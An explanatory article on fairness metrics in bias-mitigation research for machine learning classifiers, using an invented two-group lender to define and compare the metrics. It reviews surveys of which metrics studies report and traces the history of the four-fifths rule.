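# Choosing fairness metrics to evaluate bias mitigation: which metrics studies use and what a single metric hides

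## What a bias mitigation study measures

Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra care or bail. These models learn from past records and may treat groups of people differently, for example by approving women less often than men or making more mistakes about one ethnic group than another. Researchers look for such differences by grouping people by a *protected attribute*, such as sex, race or age. A *bias mitigation method* changes a model's training data, training or outputs to try to reduce these differences. A *fairness metric* measures how large a difference is.

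Researchers use fairness metrics twice, first to show that the original model has a problem and then to show that the mitigation method has reduced it, so a study's conclusion heavily depends on the choice of metric. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes the standard practice as choosing one metric, computing it as a single number on test data, and comparing that number with a fixed threshold. Ferrara considers this inadequate, partly because the number can vary widely by chance when a group is small.

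Most of the research concerns binary classification, in which the model puts each person into one of two classes, one of which brings an advantage. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced IBM's open-source fairness toolkit AIF360, calls the advantageous class the favourable label. Examples are getting a loan and not being arrested. The paper calls a group that has historically been at an advantage the privileged group.

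### How a study runs

A study usually starts from a dataset that records each person's features, protected attribute and true outcome. In the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers set part of the data aside for testing and train an ordinary model on the rest. They use the test data to measure how well the model predicts and how differently it treats the groups. Then they apply the mitigation method and measure both again.

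Mitigation methods fall into three types, according to where they intervene.

- **Pre-processing** changes the training data before a model learns from it. Reweighing, for instance, gives each training example a weight that depends on its group and its label, so that combinations too rare in the data count for more.
- **In-processing** changes how the model learns. In adversarial debiasing, an adversary model tries to guess the protected attribute from the predictor's output, and training penalises the predictor whenever the adversary succeeds.
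- **Post-processing** leaves the trained model alone and changes its outputs. Most classifiers produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to choose a separate threshold for each group, with some randomisation where necessary, so that the decisions meet a fairness condition at the smallest loss in predictive performance.

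The type of method people can use often depends on what they can access. Those who can treat a model only as a black box can use only post-processing, according to Bellamy and colleagues. In-processing is the most popular type among researchers. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using more than one type. In-processing was also the most common type among the GitHub projects that *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) covers, at 44.8%. Like researchers, the developers of these projects generally calculated their bias metrics before applying a method and again afterwards.

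The results of such a comparison depend somewhat on which people are in the test data, so careful studies repeat the whole procedure. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods on eight prediction tasks with seven models. They ran each of the 938 resulting combinations 50 times, with a new random split into 70% training data and 30% test data each time, and used statistical tests to check whether the change from the original model was more than noise.

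One line of results in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what a bias mitigation study reports. The paper's pre-processing method changes the training data by recording some privileged people with a favourable label as members of the unprivileged group, until group and label no longer correlate. On the Adult data, with race as the protected attribute and an XGBoost model, accuracy stayed at 0.85, averaged over 20 runs. Three fairness metrics, all defined below, fell: statistical parity difference from 0.09 to 0.05, average odds difference from 0.06 to 0.02, and equal opportunity difference from 0.09 to 0.03. By these measures, the method reduced bias without reducing accuracy.

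A study also needs a metric for predictive performance, usually accuracy, which is the share of people for whom the model is right. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, subtracts accuracy after mitigation from accuracy before it to get an "accuracy cost". Accuracy overstates how well a model predicts when one class is rare. In the Bank Marketing data that Chen and colleagues used, 87.3% of people have the same label, so a model that gives everyone that label is 87.3% accurate without distinguishing between people at all. Chen and colleagues therefore report ten more performance metrics. Bellamy and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on truly positive cases and its accuracy on truly negative cases.

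### The loan example

An invented lender makes the definitions concrete. Its applicants belong to two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In group A 500 people would repay a loan, and in group B 300 would. That share, 50% in A and 30% in B, is the group's *base rate*. (A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The example simply supposes it.)

Approval is the positive decision and repayment is the positive outcome, so every applicant falls into one of four cells. A *true positive* is an applicant whom the model approves and who would repay the loan, and a *false positive* is one whom it approves but who would not repay. A *false negative* is an applicant whom the model refuses but who would repay, and a *true negative* is one whom it refuses and who would not repay. All the rates in the table come from the number of applicants in each cell.

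| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 400 | 210 |
| False negatives (FN) | 100 | 90 |
| False positives (FP) | 100 | 70 |
| True negatives (TN) | 400 | 630 |
| Selection rate: (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 28% |
| True positive rate: TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 10% |
| Precision: TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy: (TP + TN) / everyone | 80% | 84% |

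Over both groups together the model is right about 1,640 of 2,000 people, an accuracy of 82%.

Studies follow different conventions for which outcome counts as positive. In data on criminal reoffending, Chen and colleagues treat "will not reoffend" as the positive class because it is the favourable one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, treats reoffending as positive, so a false positive there is a person whom the tool wrongly labels high-risk. The "false positive rates" reported in two studies of the same dataset can therefore measure opposite mistakes.

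### Metrics that need only the predictions

*Statistical parity difference*, also called demographic parity difference, is the gap in selection rates:

selection rate of B − selection rate of A = 28% − 50% = −22 percentage points

The *disparate impact ratio* uses the same two rates and divides instead:

selection rate of B / selection rate of A = 28% / 50% = 0.56

A difference of 0 and a ratio of 1 both mean that the groups have equal selection rates. Computing either number doesn't require knowing who would have repaid, which makes both easy to obtain but also means that neither reflects whether the lender approved people who would repay. If the lender replaced 100 of the repayers it approved in group B with 100 applicants from the same group who would default, neither number would change.

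The loan example always subtracts A's rate from B's, so a negative number means a lower rate for B. AIF360 likewise subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's. Chen and colleagues discard the sign. Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest and divides the lowest by the highest, so its difference is never negative and its ratio never exceeds 1. Without the sign, a method that turns a gap of −10 points into one of +10 appears to have changed nothing. Narla fixes the pair of groups in advance, so the ratio can exceed 1. In that paper's two lending datasets, the model predicts default, so a ratio above 1 is unfavorable to the group in the numerator.

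Many studies treat a ratio of at least 0.8 as fair, following the "four-fifths rule". This rule is a guideline from US employment regulation, where a ratio below 0.8 counts as initial evidence of discrimination. Fairlearn's user guide *Common fairness metrics* says that applying the rule outside that setting is wrong in many scenarios. Narla notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US statute on credit discrimination, does not adopt it. The invented lender's ratio of 0.56 is a large disparity, but 0.8 is not a legal threshold for its loans.

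### Metrics that also need the true outcomes

The remaining metrics for yes-or-no decisions compare predictions with what actually happened. *Equal opportunity difference* is the gap in true positive rates:

true positive rate of B − true positive rate of A = 70% − 80% = −10 points

The underlying condition, which Hardt and colleagues proposed with loans in mind, is that people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one. The lender refuses 30 of every 100 applicants in group B who would repay, and 20 of every 100 in group A. The metric leaves out applicants who would default.

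*Equalized odds*, from the same paper, brings them in. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

true positive rate of B = true positive rate of A, and false positive rate of B = false positive rate of A

The loan model fails on both counts, with a gap of −10 points in each rate. Equalized odds is a condition that a model meets or fails, and anyone who wants one number for the size of the failure has to combine two gaps. There is no agreed way of doing it. Fairlearn returns the larger gap by default, without its sign, which is 10 points for the lender. Hort and colleagues print a formula that adds the two signed gaps, which gives −20. The common choice in mitigation studies is the *average odds difference*:

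½ × [(true positive rate of B − true positive rate of A) + (false positive rate of B − false positive rate of A)] = ½ × (−10 − 10) = −10 points

This average can be zero even when a model violates equalized odds, because a gap of +10 points and a gap of −10 points cancel out. AIF360's documentation says a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds", which is wrong in this case. Suppose a model's approval rate is 10 points lower for B's repayers than for A's, and 10 points higher for B's defaulters than for A's. The model is worse at telling repayers from defaulters in group B, but the average is still zero. The signed average does capture when a model is stricter or more lenient towards one group across the board, as the lender's is towards B.

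Averaging the absolute values of the two gaps keeps them from cancelling out. Chen and colleagues define the average odds difference this way, while Xiao and colleagues keep the signs. AIF360 offers the unsigned version as a separate function, the average odds error. Fairlearn's developers discussed on GitHub whether to add an averaged metric. One was surprised that AIF360 let the gaps cancel, since the point of looking at the two rates is to separate them. Another objected even to the unsigned average, because a very low rate of one error can offset a very high rate of the other, and said they would generally advise computing the two error rates separately. Separate rates are also more useful to readers, who need to know which formula a study used before they can interpret an average odds difference near zero.

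*Error rate difference* compares the share of wrong predictions of either kind:

error rate of B − error rate of A = 16% − 20% = −4 points

By this metric group B is the better served. Part of the reason is arithmetic that has little to do with how the model treats anyone. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) gives the relation between accuracy and the other rates:

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

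A group's accuracy thus depends on its mix of repayers and non-repayers as well as on the model's success with each. If a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, it satisfies equalized odds exactly. But if 50% of group A and 30% of group B repay, it classifies 85% of group A and 87% of group B correctly. A lender that refused everyone would be correct for 50% of group A and 70% of group B, so group B's 84% accuracy in the loan example is a smaller improvement over that baseline than group A's 80%.

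*Predictive parity* turns the question round. Equal opportunity starts from the people who would repay and looks at how many got a loan; predictive parity starts from the people who got a loan and looks at how many repay:

precision of B = precision of A

The lender's precision is 75% in group B and 80% in group A, a gap of −5 points. One in four of the loans it grants in B default, compared with one in five in A. A bank manager would probably notice this gap before any of the others, because it shows up in the accounts.

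### Calibration, which needs the scores

Everything so far works on final decisions. *Calibration* concerns the scores behind them. In Chouldechova's definition a score is well calibrated if, at every value of the score, the same share of people in each group has the positive outcome:

share of B with score *s* who repay = share of A with score *s* who repay, for every *s*

Hort and colleagues describe a further requirement, often given the same name, that the score be a true probability. Of 100 people with a score of 0.75, 75 should turn out positive. If only 60% of the people with that score repaid in each group, the score could meet Chouldechova's condition but would fail this one.

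Calibration is similar to predictive parity but is measured at each score, so a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once a threshold turns it into decisions. Suppose approved applicants score either 0.6 or 0.9, and each score matches the repayment rate in both groups. If three quarters of the approved people in A score 0.9 and only a quarter of those in B do, then 82.5% of A's loans are repaid and 67.5% of B's. The rates differ because the groups' scores are distributed differently above the threshold. Calibration can't be measured for the invented lender, because that example contains decisions but no scores.

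### One model, several verdicts

The table gathers the definitions, what each one requires, and what it gives for the lender before any mitigation.

| Metric | Formula or condition | Data needed | Loan example, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Gap in selection rates | Predictions | −22 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | Selection rate of B / selection rate of A | Predictions | 0.56 |
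| Equal opportunity difference | Gap in true positive rates | Predictions, true labels | −10 points |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates both equal | Predictions, true labels | Fails: −10 and −10 points |
| Average odds difference | Mean of the true and false positive rate gaps | Predictions, true labels | −10 points (10 unsigned) |
| Error rate difference | Gap in shares of wrong predictions | Predictions, true labels | −4 points |
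| Predictive parity | Precision equal | Predictions, true labels | Fails: −5 points |
| Calibration | Same share of positives at each score | Scores, true labels | Not computable |

All the rows describe the same 2,000 decisions. A study would show a severe disparity against group B if it reported only selection rates, but a slight advantage for B if it reported only error rates, in which case the researchers might see nothing to mitigate.

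It is possible to say exactly how the −22 points in selection rates relate to the −10 points in the true and false positive rates. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, prove an identity that splits a selection rate gap into three parts. Written for the loan example, it is:

selection rate gap = (base rate of B × true positive rate gap) + ((1 − base rate of B) × false positive rate gap) + (base rate gap × (true positive rate of A − false positive rate of A))

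With the lender's figures, the parts are 0.3 × (−10) = −3, 0.7 × (−10) = −7 and −0.2 × 60 = −12 points. So 10 of the 22 points arise because the model approves people in B less often than people in A with the same true outcome. The other 12 arise because fewer people in B would repay, and they would remain if the model gave B the same true and false positive rates as A. Even a lender that approved exactly the 500 people in A and the 300 in B who would repay would have a gap of −20 points. Whether the 12 points count as unfair depends on why B's base rate is lower and how far one trusts the repayment records.

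## Which fairness metrics published studies report

Someone evaluating the invented lender could correctly report a gap of either 22 points or 4. Several research teams have counted which metrics studies report. The survey of bias mitigation research by Hort and colleagues has the largest count.

The survey began with 100 publications from four older surveys. More papers came from searches of six databases in October 2021 and again in July 2022, and from the references of the papers it kept. Asking authors to check the descriptions of their work brought in another 32 papers. The survey includes only classification with tabular data (the kind that fits in a spreadsheet), so its counts leave out work that deals solely with images or text. The counts describe practice up to about the middle of 2022.

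### Selection rates come first

Of the 341 publications, 324 include experiments. Between them, these used 109 different fairness metrics. The average publication used two, and 45% used only one. If the average is exactly two, the other 55% used nearly three each. The six most common metrics were:

| Metric | Publications | Share of the 324 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 136 | 42% |
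| Equal opportunity difference | 91 | 28% |
| Disparate impact ratio or p-rule | 60 | 19% |
| Equalized odds | 51 | 16% |
| False positive rate difference | 38 | 12% |
| Accuracy difference | 29 | 9% |

The survey's text lists 90 for equal opportunity and 52 for equalized odds, but its table lists 91 and 51. The p-rule is the disparate impact ratio with the smaller rate always in the numerator, as in Fairlearn. Accuracy difference is the error rate difference with the opposite sign.

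Most of the other metrics appear in few publications. Seven publications tested for *causal discrimination*, which occurs when changing only a person's protected attribute changes the prediction. Four used *consistency*, which compares each person's prediction with those for the most similar people in the data. Predictive parity and calibration are not among the six most used metrics.

Statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio both compare selection rates, so a publication that reports both makes the same comparison twice. Their counts add up to 196, but that total includes publications that report both metrics two times. Between 136 and 196 of the 324 publications (42% to 60%) therefore compare selection rates.

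The difference and the ratio can still give different impressions of a mitigation method. Suppose the lender halves its approvals in both groups, from 50% to 25% in A and from 28% to 14% in B. The difference shrinks from −22 points to −11, which looks like a big improvement. The ratio stays at 0.56, because an applicant from B is still only slightly more than half as likely to get a loan as one from A. Hort and colleagues cite an earlier survey of discrimination measures that advises against ratios because they are harder to interpret, but in this case the ratio is more informative than the difference.

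Other metrics also overlap. For example, equalized odds includes the gap that equal opportunity difference measures. *Fair Enough* (2021) sorts 30 metrics into clusters of correlated ones and recommends reporting one metric from each cluster that responds to changes in the data. So the number of metrics a paper reports is only a rough guide to how thorough its evaluation was.

Statistical parity difference ranks first partly because the table counts each metric separately, and there are fewer ways to compare selection rates than to compare errors or accuracy. Grouped together, the two kinds of metric are about equally common. The two that compare selection rates have 196 uses, and the four that compare errors or accuracy have 209, though both totals count some publications more than once.

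The counts also group metrics by name, so they do not show which equalized odds formula the 51 publications used. They cannot show which metric an author's conclusion rested on, what the author calculated but left out, or whether the metric suited the decision. Many authors evidently thought their own choice too narrow, since 40 publications named further metrics as future work, the most common suggestion for extending the experiments.

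### Mostly the same datasets

Studies mostly compute these metrics on the same few datasets. Adult, which contains 1994 census data, appears in 249 of the 324 publications (77%). COMPAS appears in 166 (51%). It contains records of criminal defendants and is named after a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, appears in 97 (30%), and no other dataset appears in as many as 15%. Hort and colleagues found 81 existing datasets, 48 of which appeared in only one publication. Publications used 2.7 datasets on average, and 70% tested their method on only one type of model.

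Much of what the field knows about statistical parity difference thus comes from the same few datasets, and the two most popular, Adult and COMPAS, both have critics. Hort and colleagues cite Ding and others, who found that results on Adult, for both models and mitigation methods, depend on the income threshold, so the conventional $50,000 may not be representative. They also cite Bao and others, who argue that researchers should not use COMPAS as a generic test without regard to the criminal justice setting. Hort and colleagues still advise new studies to include both datasets so that readers can compare the results with older ones.

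Researchers often simplify the groups too, and most of the publications compare only two. A common way of preparing the COMPAS data merges six demographic categories into "Caucasian" and "not Caucasian". Any metric calculated afterwards cannot show differences among the five groups in the second category.

*Bias Begins with Data* (2025) makes the same criticism of datasets. It describes comparisons of mitigation methods as often limited by a narrow, inconsistently chosen set of benchmarks that covers only some of the problems the methods are supposed to address.

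Adult, COMPAS and German Credit include an outcome label for each person, so a study that uses them can calculate error-based metrics from predictions it already has. Missing outcome data therefore doesn't explain why some of these studies report only one metric. Outside research it can be a reason, since a lender may report selection rates because it doesn't know who would have repaid.

### Software engineering studies report metrics in sets

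A more recent count comes from software engineering, where researchers treat unfairness as a defect to find and repair. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, searched the Scopus database for papers that mention both "software" and "fairness", first in August 2024 and again in September 2025. They excluded surveys and papers shorter than eight pages, and kept 95 studies from the 1,722 results and a search through citations. Of these, 56 try to mitigate bias, and the rest only look for it or explain it.

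Nepomuceno and Petrillo's table lists 26 studies for average odds difference, 25 for statistical parity difference, 24 for equal opportunity difference and 13 for disparate impact, so the first three are effectively tied. Two studies used *counterfactual fairness*, which uses a causal model to test whether a person would have received the same prediction if their protected attribute had been different. Each row also includes related metrics, which may be why average odds difference ranks first here but is missing from Hort and colleagues' top six. Equalized odds has no separate row, and Nepomuceno and Petrillo probably counted it with average odds.

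The table lists the studies behind each number, so one can count how many metrics each study used. Of the 32 studies, 28 appear under at least two metrics, and 17 appear under all three of the most common metrics. Only four (13%) appear under a single metric, compared with 45% of publications in the older survey. Another two appear only under statistical parity and disparate impact, which are two forms of the same comparison.

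Studies report average odds, statistical parity and equal opportunity most often, and at nearly the same rate, because they tend to use the same metrics. Xiao and colleagues reported these three for the Adult data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) takes its three fairness metrics and five performance metrics from recent software fairness studies.

The table is not enough to conclude that single-metric papers are disappearing, because it leaves out 63 of the 95 studies, including 32 of the 56 that mitigate bias. Some of the omitted studies concern *individual fairness*, the idea that similar people should get similar predictions, for which Nepomuceno and Petrillo found no standard metric. Others may use a single metric too rare to have a row. There seems to be no newer count of metrics per paper on the scale of the survey by Hort and colleagues, so its 45% remains the best general figure,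 although it is more than four years old.

*Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 studies of methods that work on the data, such as reweighting, relabelling or collecting more of it. It finds that most of these studies treat fairness metrics as secondary or as an afterthought, with limited empirical depth.

### Healthcare studies compare accuracy

Medical researchers choose different metrics. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that tried to reduce bias in clinical algorithms, and 80% of the studies looked at racial or ethnic bias. The review appeared in June 2026 but only covers studies up to November 2022, because the reviewers wanted to keep the years before ChatGPT separate. Its evidence of what researchers do is therefore about as old as the general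 survey's.

Sixteen of the 35 studies (46%) compared accuracy or a related measure between groups, which the review calls accuracy equality. Nine (26%) used metrics based on selection rates, eight (23%) used calibration, six used equal opportunity and three used equalized odds. The review's text gives the number of studies using selection-rate metrics as nine in one place and eleven in another. The higher figure counts two studies twice, because the review's table lists them under both statistical parity and disparate impact.

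The same table lists 23 of the 35 studies under one metric and ten under two or more, and omits the other two studies. By that count, single-metric studies would be more common in healthcare than in mitigation research generally. The comparison is rough, though, because "accuracy equality" is a broad heading that also covers measures such as the false discovery rate (the share of positive predictions that are wrong), so a study listed only under that heading could have compared several rates. Gadhoumi and colleagues add that many studies used general performance measures instead of established fairness metrics.

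Thirty of the 35 studies (86%) reported that their method reduced bias or improved fairness, three reported that it was ineffective, and two found no effect. These are the authors' own verdicts, made without a common definition of success or a common threshold for it. No research team asked the people affected how large a reduction would matter clinically. The 86% is therefore a poor estimate of how often mitigation works. Success is easier to report when authors choose both the metric and the amount of change that counts, and Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect that studies with disappointing results are also less likely to be published.

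Some medical studies of bias use no fairness metric. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of models built on electronic health records, found through a search covering January 2010 to December 2023. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested 17 mitigation methods.) Eight of the 20 studies used only performance metrics, such as accuracy or sensitivity, the medical name for the true positive rate. The other twelve used fairness metrics, and some used more than one kind. Nine compared error rates between groups, three compared selection rates, two compared scores and one used calibration.

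All five studies that only looked for bias used fairness metrics, but eight of the 15 that tried to remove it did not. This is odd, since a study that claims to have reduced a difference between groups needs to measure that difference. Part of the explanation may be which measures Chen, Wang and colleagues counted as fairness metrics. If a study reports sensitivity separately for men and women, subtracting one from the other gives the equal opportunity difference, even if the term doesn't appear in the paper. A single sensitivity for all patients contains no information about groups. The count of studies without fairness metrics does not separate these two cases.

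Fairness metrics are even rarer in medical prediction research that doesn't attempt to mitigate bias. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 45 highly cited articles, 23 on cardiovascular disease from 2013 to 2023 and 22 on COVID-19 from 2021 to 2023, and found none that evaluated a fairness metric. The reviewers had expected little from the cardiovascular articles, since many of those studies began before the metrics were well known, but had thought the COVID-19 articles might do better. Some articles compared a model's performance between the sexes or between racial groups, usually without discussing what the differences meant for fairness. The review covered only prominent articles on two diseases, so its result applies to influential work in those areas and isn't comparable with the 45% figure for mitigation studies.

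Reporting was slightly better in palliative care. Of the 121 studies reviewed in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, eight (6.6%) reported how well the model worked for different groups or applied a mitigation method. Another eight acknowledged possible disparities without formally evaluating them, and the remaining 105 did not mention equity. Some of the more careful studies are from 2025. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a trade-press report on a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes clinical fairness metrics themselves as fragmented and poorly validated.

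### Why the ranking differs by field

These rankings differ partly because reviewers sort metrics in different ways. Grouping the metrics by what they compare removes much of this effect, and the table does so for the four reviews that give enough detail. The first row covers only the six most common metrics in Hort and colleagues' review, and it gives ranges because their totals do not show how many publications used several metrics.

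| Field and period | Studies | Compare selection rates | Compare error or accuracy rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias mitigation in general, to mid-2022 | 324 | 136 to 196 | 91 to 209 |
| Software fairness, to September 2025 | 95 | 26 | 28 |
| Healthcare mitigation, to November 2022 | 35 | 9 | 24 |
| Health-record models, to December 2023 | 20 | 3 | 9 |

Software engineering studies compare error rates and selection rates about equally often, while medical studies compare error rates roughly three times as often as selection rates. Even with so few medical studies, that gap is too large to be explained by differences in how metrics are labeled.

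The purpose of the prediction probably explains most of it. In lending or hiring, people want the positive decision, so it makes sense to ask whether each group gets its share. A positive result on a medical test helps only those who have the condition. If a disease is more common in one group, an accurate test will flag more people in that group, just as a lender with perfect foresight would approve more people in group A. Equalizing the rates would mean missing sick patients in one group or wrongly flagging healthy ones in the other. Calibration matters in medicine because doctors often act on the risk estimate, such as when they weigh a patient's chance of a heart attack against a drug's side effects. An estimate that runs too low for one group leads to too little treatment.

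Selection rates can also mislead in medicine and education because the model may not be making a yes-or-no decision. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) describes equalized odds and ABROCA as widely used in research on student data. ABROCA works on scores. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives a curve for each group, and ABROCA is the area between the two groups' curves. It suits a model that predicts which students may fail a course before anyone has set the threshold for offering help.

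Recommender systems, which choose the films, songs or products that a user sees, are even less like the loan example. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) reviewed 24 studies from 2019 to 2025 that tested mitigation over repeated rounds of retraining or with live users. Of these, 54% measured only performance, such as how often users clicked, 17% measured only fairness and 29% measured both. The most common fairness measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which is zero when every person or item has an equal share. One of the two studies that were not about recommendations dealt partly with loan applications. It measured fairness as the difference in loans granted to men and women, which is similar to statistical parity difference.

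## How studies come to choose their metrics

Most authors justify a fairness metric by noting that earlier papers used it. In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler recorded how each of 312 articles justified its metrics. The articles, published between January 2015 and March 2025, assessed predictive algorithms on real-world data.

| Justification | Articles | Share |
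|---|---|---|
| Earlier use, without evidence that the metric suits the new setting | 235 | 75.3% |
| A plausible argument, without evidence | 32 | 10.3% |
| Evidence that the metric is valid in this setting | 15 | 4.8% |
| Replication of an earlier study | 11 | 3.5% |

The other 19 articles apparently gave no explanation. Authors may cite a paper for a metric they chose for other reasons, and some of the 235 articles may leave out good reasons for the choice. Putman and colleagues also examined how articles justified their fairness analysis as a whole. Only 14 (4.5%) justified it by naming a law or policy to test against. No authors consulted the people the algorithm applied to.

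The survey also counted metrics per article, more recently than Hort and colleagues did. The median article used three metrics, and 45.8% used two or fewer. In 2022, Hort and colleagues found that 45% of studies used only one metric. That share is therefore probably lower in recent work, although the two surveys cover somewhat different kinds of article.

### Precedent and software

Researchers have a good reason to reuse an earlier paper's metric, because comparing algorithms requires a common measure. In the survey, 275 of the 312 articles (88.1%) compared one algorithm with another. If a paper proposes a new mitigation method and reports only an unfamiliar metric, readers can't tell whether the method outperforms earlier ones.

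When a paper chooses a metric because earlier papers used it, it strengthens the precedent without giving any new reason to use the metric. Putman and colleagues describe articles that correctly say no single definition of fairness fits every situation but then give no reason for their own choice, as if every definition were equally valid. The lack of a universal definition makes it more important for authors to explain their choice.

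Software makes some precedents especially easy to follow. AIF360 supplies datasets, mitigation methods and metrics in one package. Chen and colleagues used five datasets available in AIF360 and all ten methods listed on its homepage, in both cases following earlier studies. The toolkit also limits which metrics some of these methods can target. For example, reject option classification changes the model's least certain predictions to favour the unprivileged group. AIF360 lets users target statistical parity difference, average odds difference or equal opportunity difference with this method, and these are the three metrics that software engineering studies report most often. The match doesn't prove that the toolkit made these metrics common, since its developers may have included metrics that were already popular.

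These toolkits have a wide reach. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) give download figures for four open-source toolkits that total about 675,000 by February 2022, with Fairlearn accounting for more than half. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one person can install a package many times. Watkins and Chen also found a data scientist who looked for a recommended fairness threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used AIF360's threshold of 0.8 instead. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a default in one toolkit can spread to the users of another.

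### The method's own target

Some mitigation methods take a fairness metric as an input and optimise for it. Eight of the 17 methods that Chen and colleagues tested are three AIF360 algorithms, each run with two or three target metrics. Authors naturally score such a method on its target metric. That score shows whether the optimisation worked and whether a fairness condition met on the training data still holds for new people, which is not guaranteed.

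The statistical parity difference measures little beyond the gap in approval rates between groups. If a method equalises the invented lender's approval rates, the difference will be close to zero whether the extra loans go to people who repay or to people who default.

*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) describes a similar circularity among firms that develop hiring tools. Developers often test a model for differences in selection rates, remove the input data that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Because the firm revises the model until it passes, passing is not independent evidence that the model is fair.

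Automating the search adds another problem, because the developer may have little idea which alternatives the algorithm rejected. An algorithm instructed to find the most accurate model with a selection ratio of at least 0.8 might return one that relies heavily on where candidates went to school, unless the instruction rules that out.

### Labels that nobody has, or nobody trusts

Sometimes only selection rates can be compared, because an employer, like a lender, never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. A court examining the employer's decisions therefore cannot calculate error rates for all applicants. Raghavan and Kim accept selection-rate tests as a starting point in such cases, but point out that developers have outcomes for their training data and can calculate error rates before anyone uses the model.

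Even when labels exist, errors in them can hide a disparity. Suppose 100 of the people in group B whom the lender refused and recorded as defaulters would in fact have repaid. Group B then has 400 repayers instead of 300, and the lender approved 210 of them. Its true positive rate is 52.5% instead of 70%, so the equal opportunity difference is −27.5 points instead of the −10 calculated from the records. The statistical parity difference is −22 points either way.

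This is probably the best reason to prefer selection rates, and Raghavan and Kim count it in their favour. But it applies only when there are grounds for distrusting the labels. A study that reports accuracy on the same labels already relies on them, at least for that purpose, and would need to explain why they are good enough to measure accuracy but not errors by group.

Raghavan and Kim also object that a model that makes purely random predictions passes any test of selection rates. The same is true of equalized odds. If the lender approved a random 40% of each group, both groups would have true and false positive rates of about 40%. This is a reason to report accuracy with any of these metrics.

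### How a hiring guideline became a threshold

Watkins and Chen trace the four-fifths rule to guidance that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. The drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the commission's staff could not realistically run one, so they chose a simple threshold instead. Some favoured 70% and others 90%, and they settled on 80%. This story comes from a later account of the drafting meeting, and Watkins and Chen found no official justification for the number.

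Federal agencies adopted the ratio in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), had up to 80,000 investigations a year to sort through. Officials used a ratio below 0.8 to help decide which employers deserved attention first.

The guideline is based on the legal doctrine of *disparate impact*, under which an employment practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a group, even unintentionally. A ratio cannot settle such a case. The plaintiff must first show that the practice caused a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would serve equally well. According to Raghavan and Kim, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact,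 and courts generally rely on tests of statistical significance.

In 2015 a computer science paper by Feldman and others turned the four-fifths guideline into a formula, under which a dataset has "disparate impact" if the minority's rate of positive outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority's. Watkins and Chen describe how the formula differs from the guideline. Agencies would generally regard a ratio that low as evidence of disparate impact, but the formula makes it the definition. The formula also applies to any decision with a good and a bad outcome, not only to hiring and promotion. It compares the minority with the majority rather than with the group that has the highest selection rate, which may be a different group.

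Of the seven toolkits and commercial products that Watkins and Chen examined, all but Fairlearn suggest an 80% threshold. One that does, Fairplay's Mortgage Fairness Monitor, is made for lenders, although US fair lending rules do not adopt the threshold. Disparate or adverse impact is also among the usual metrics in housing, according to *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025).

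One toolkit, Aequitas, goes further and treats any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, whatever the metric. The loan example shows how arbitrary this can be. The lender approves 70% of repayers in group B and 80% in group A, a ratio of 0.875, which passes. The same decisions fail when measured by refusals, because the lender refuses 30% of repayers in B and 20% in A, a ratio of 1.5.

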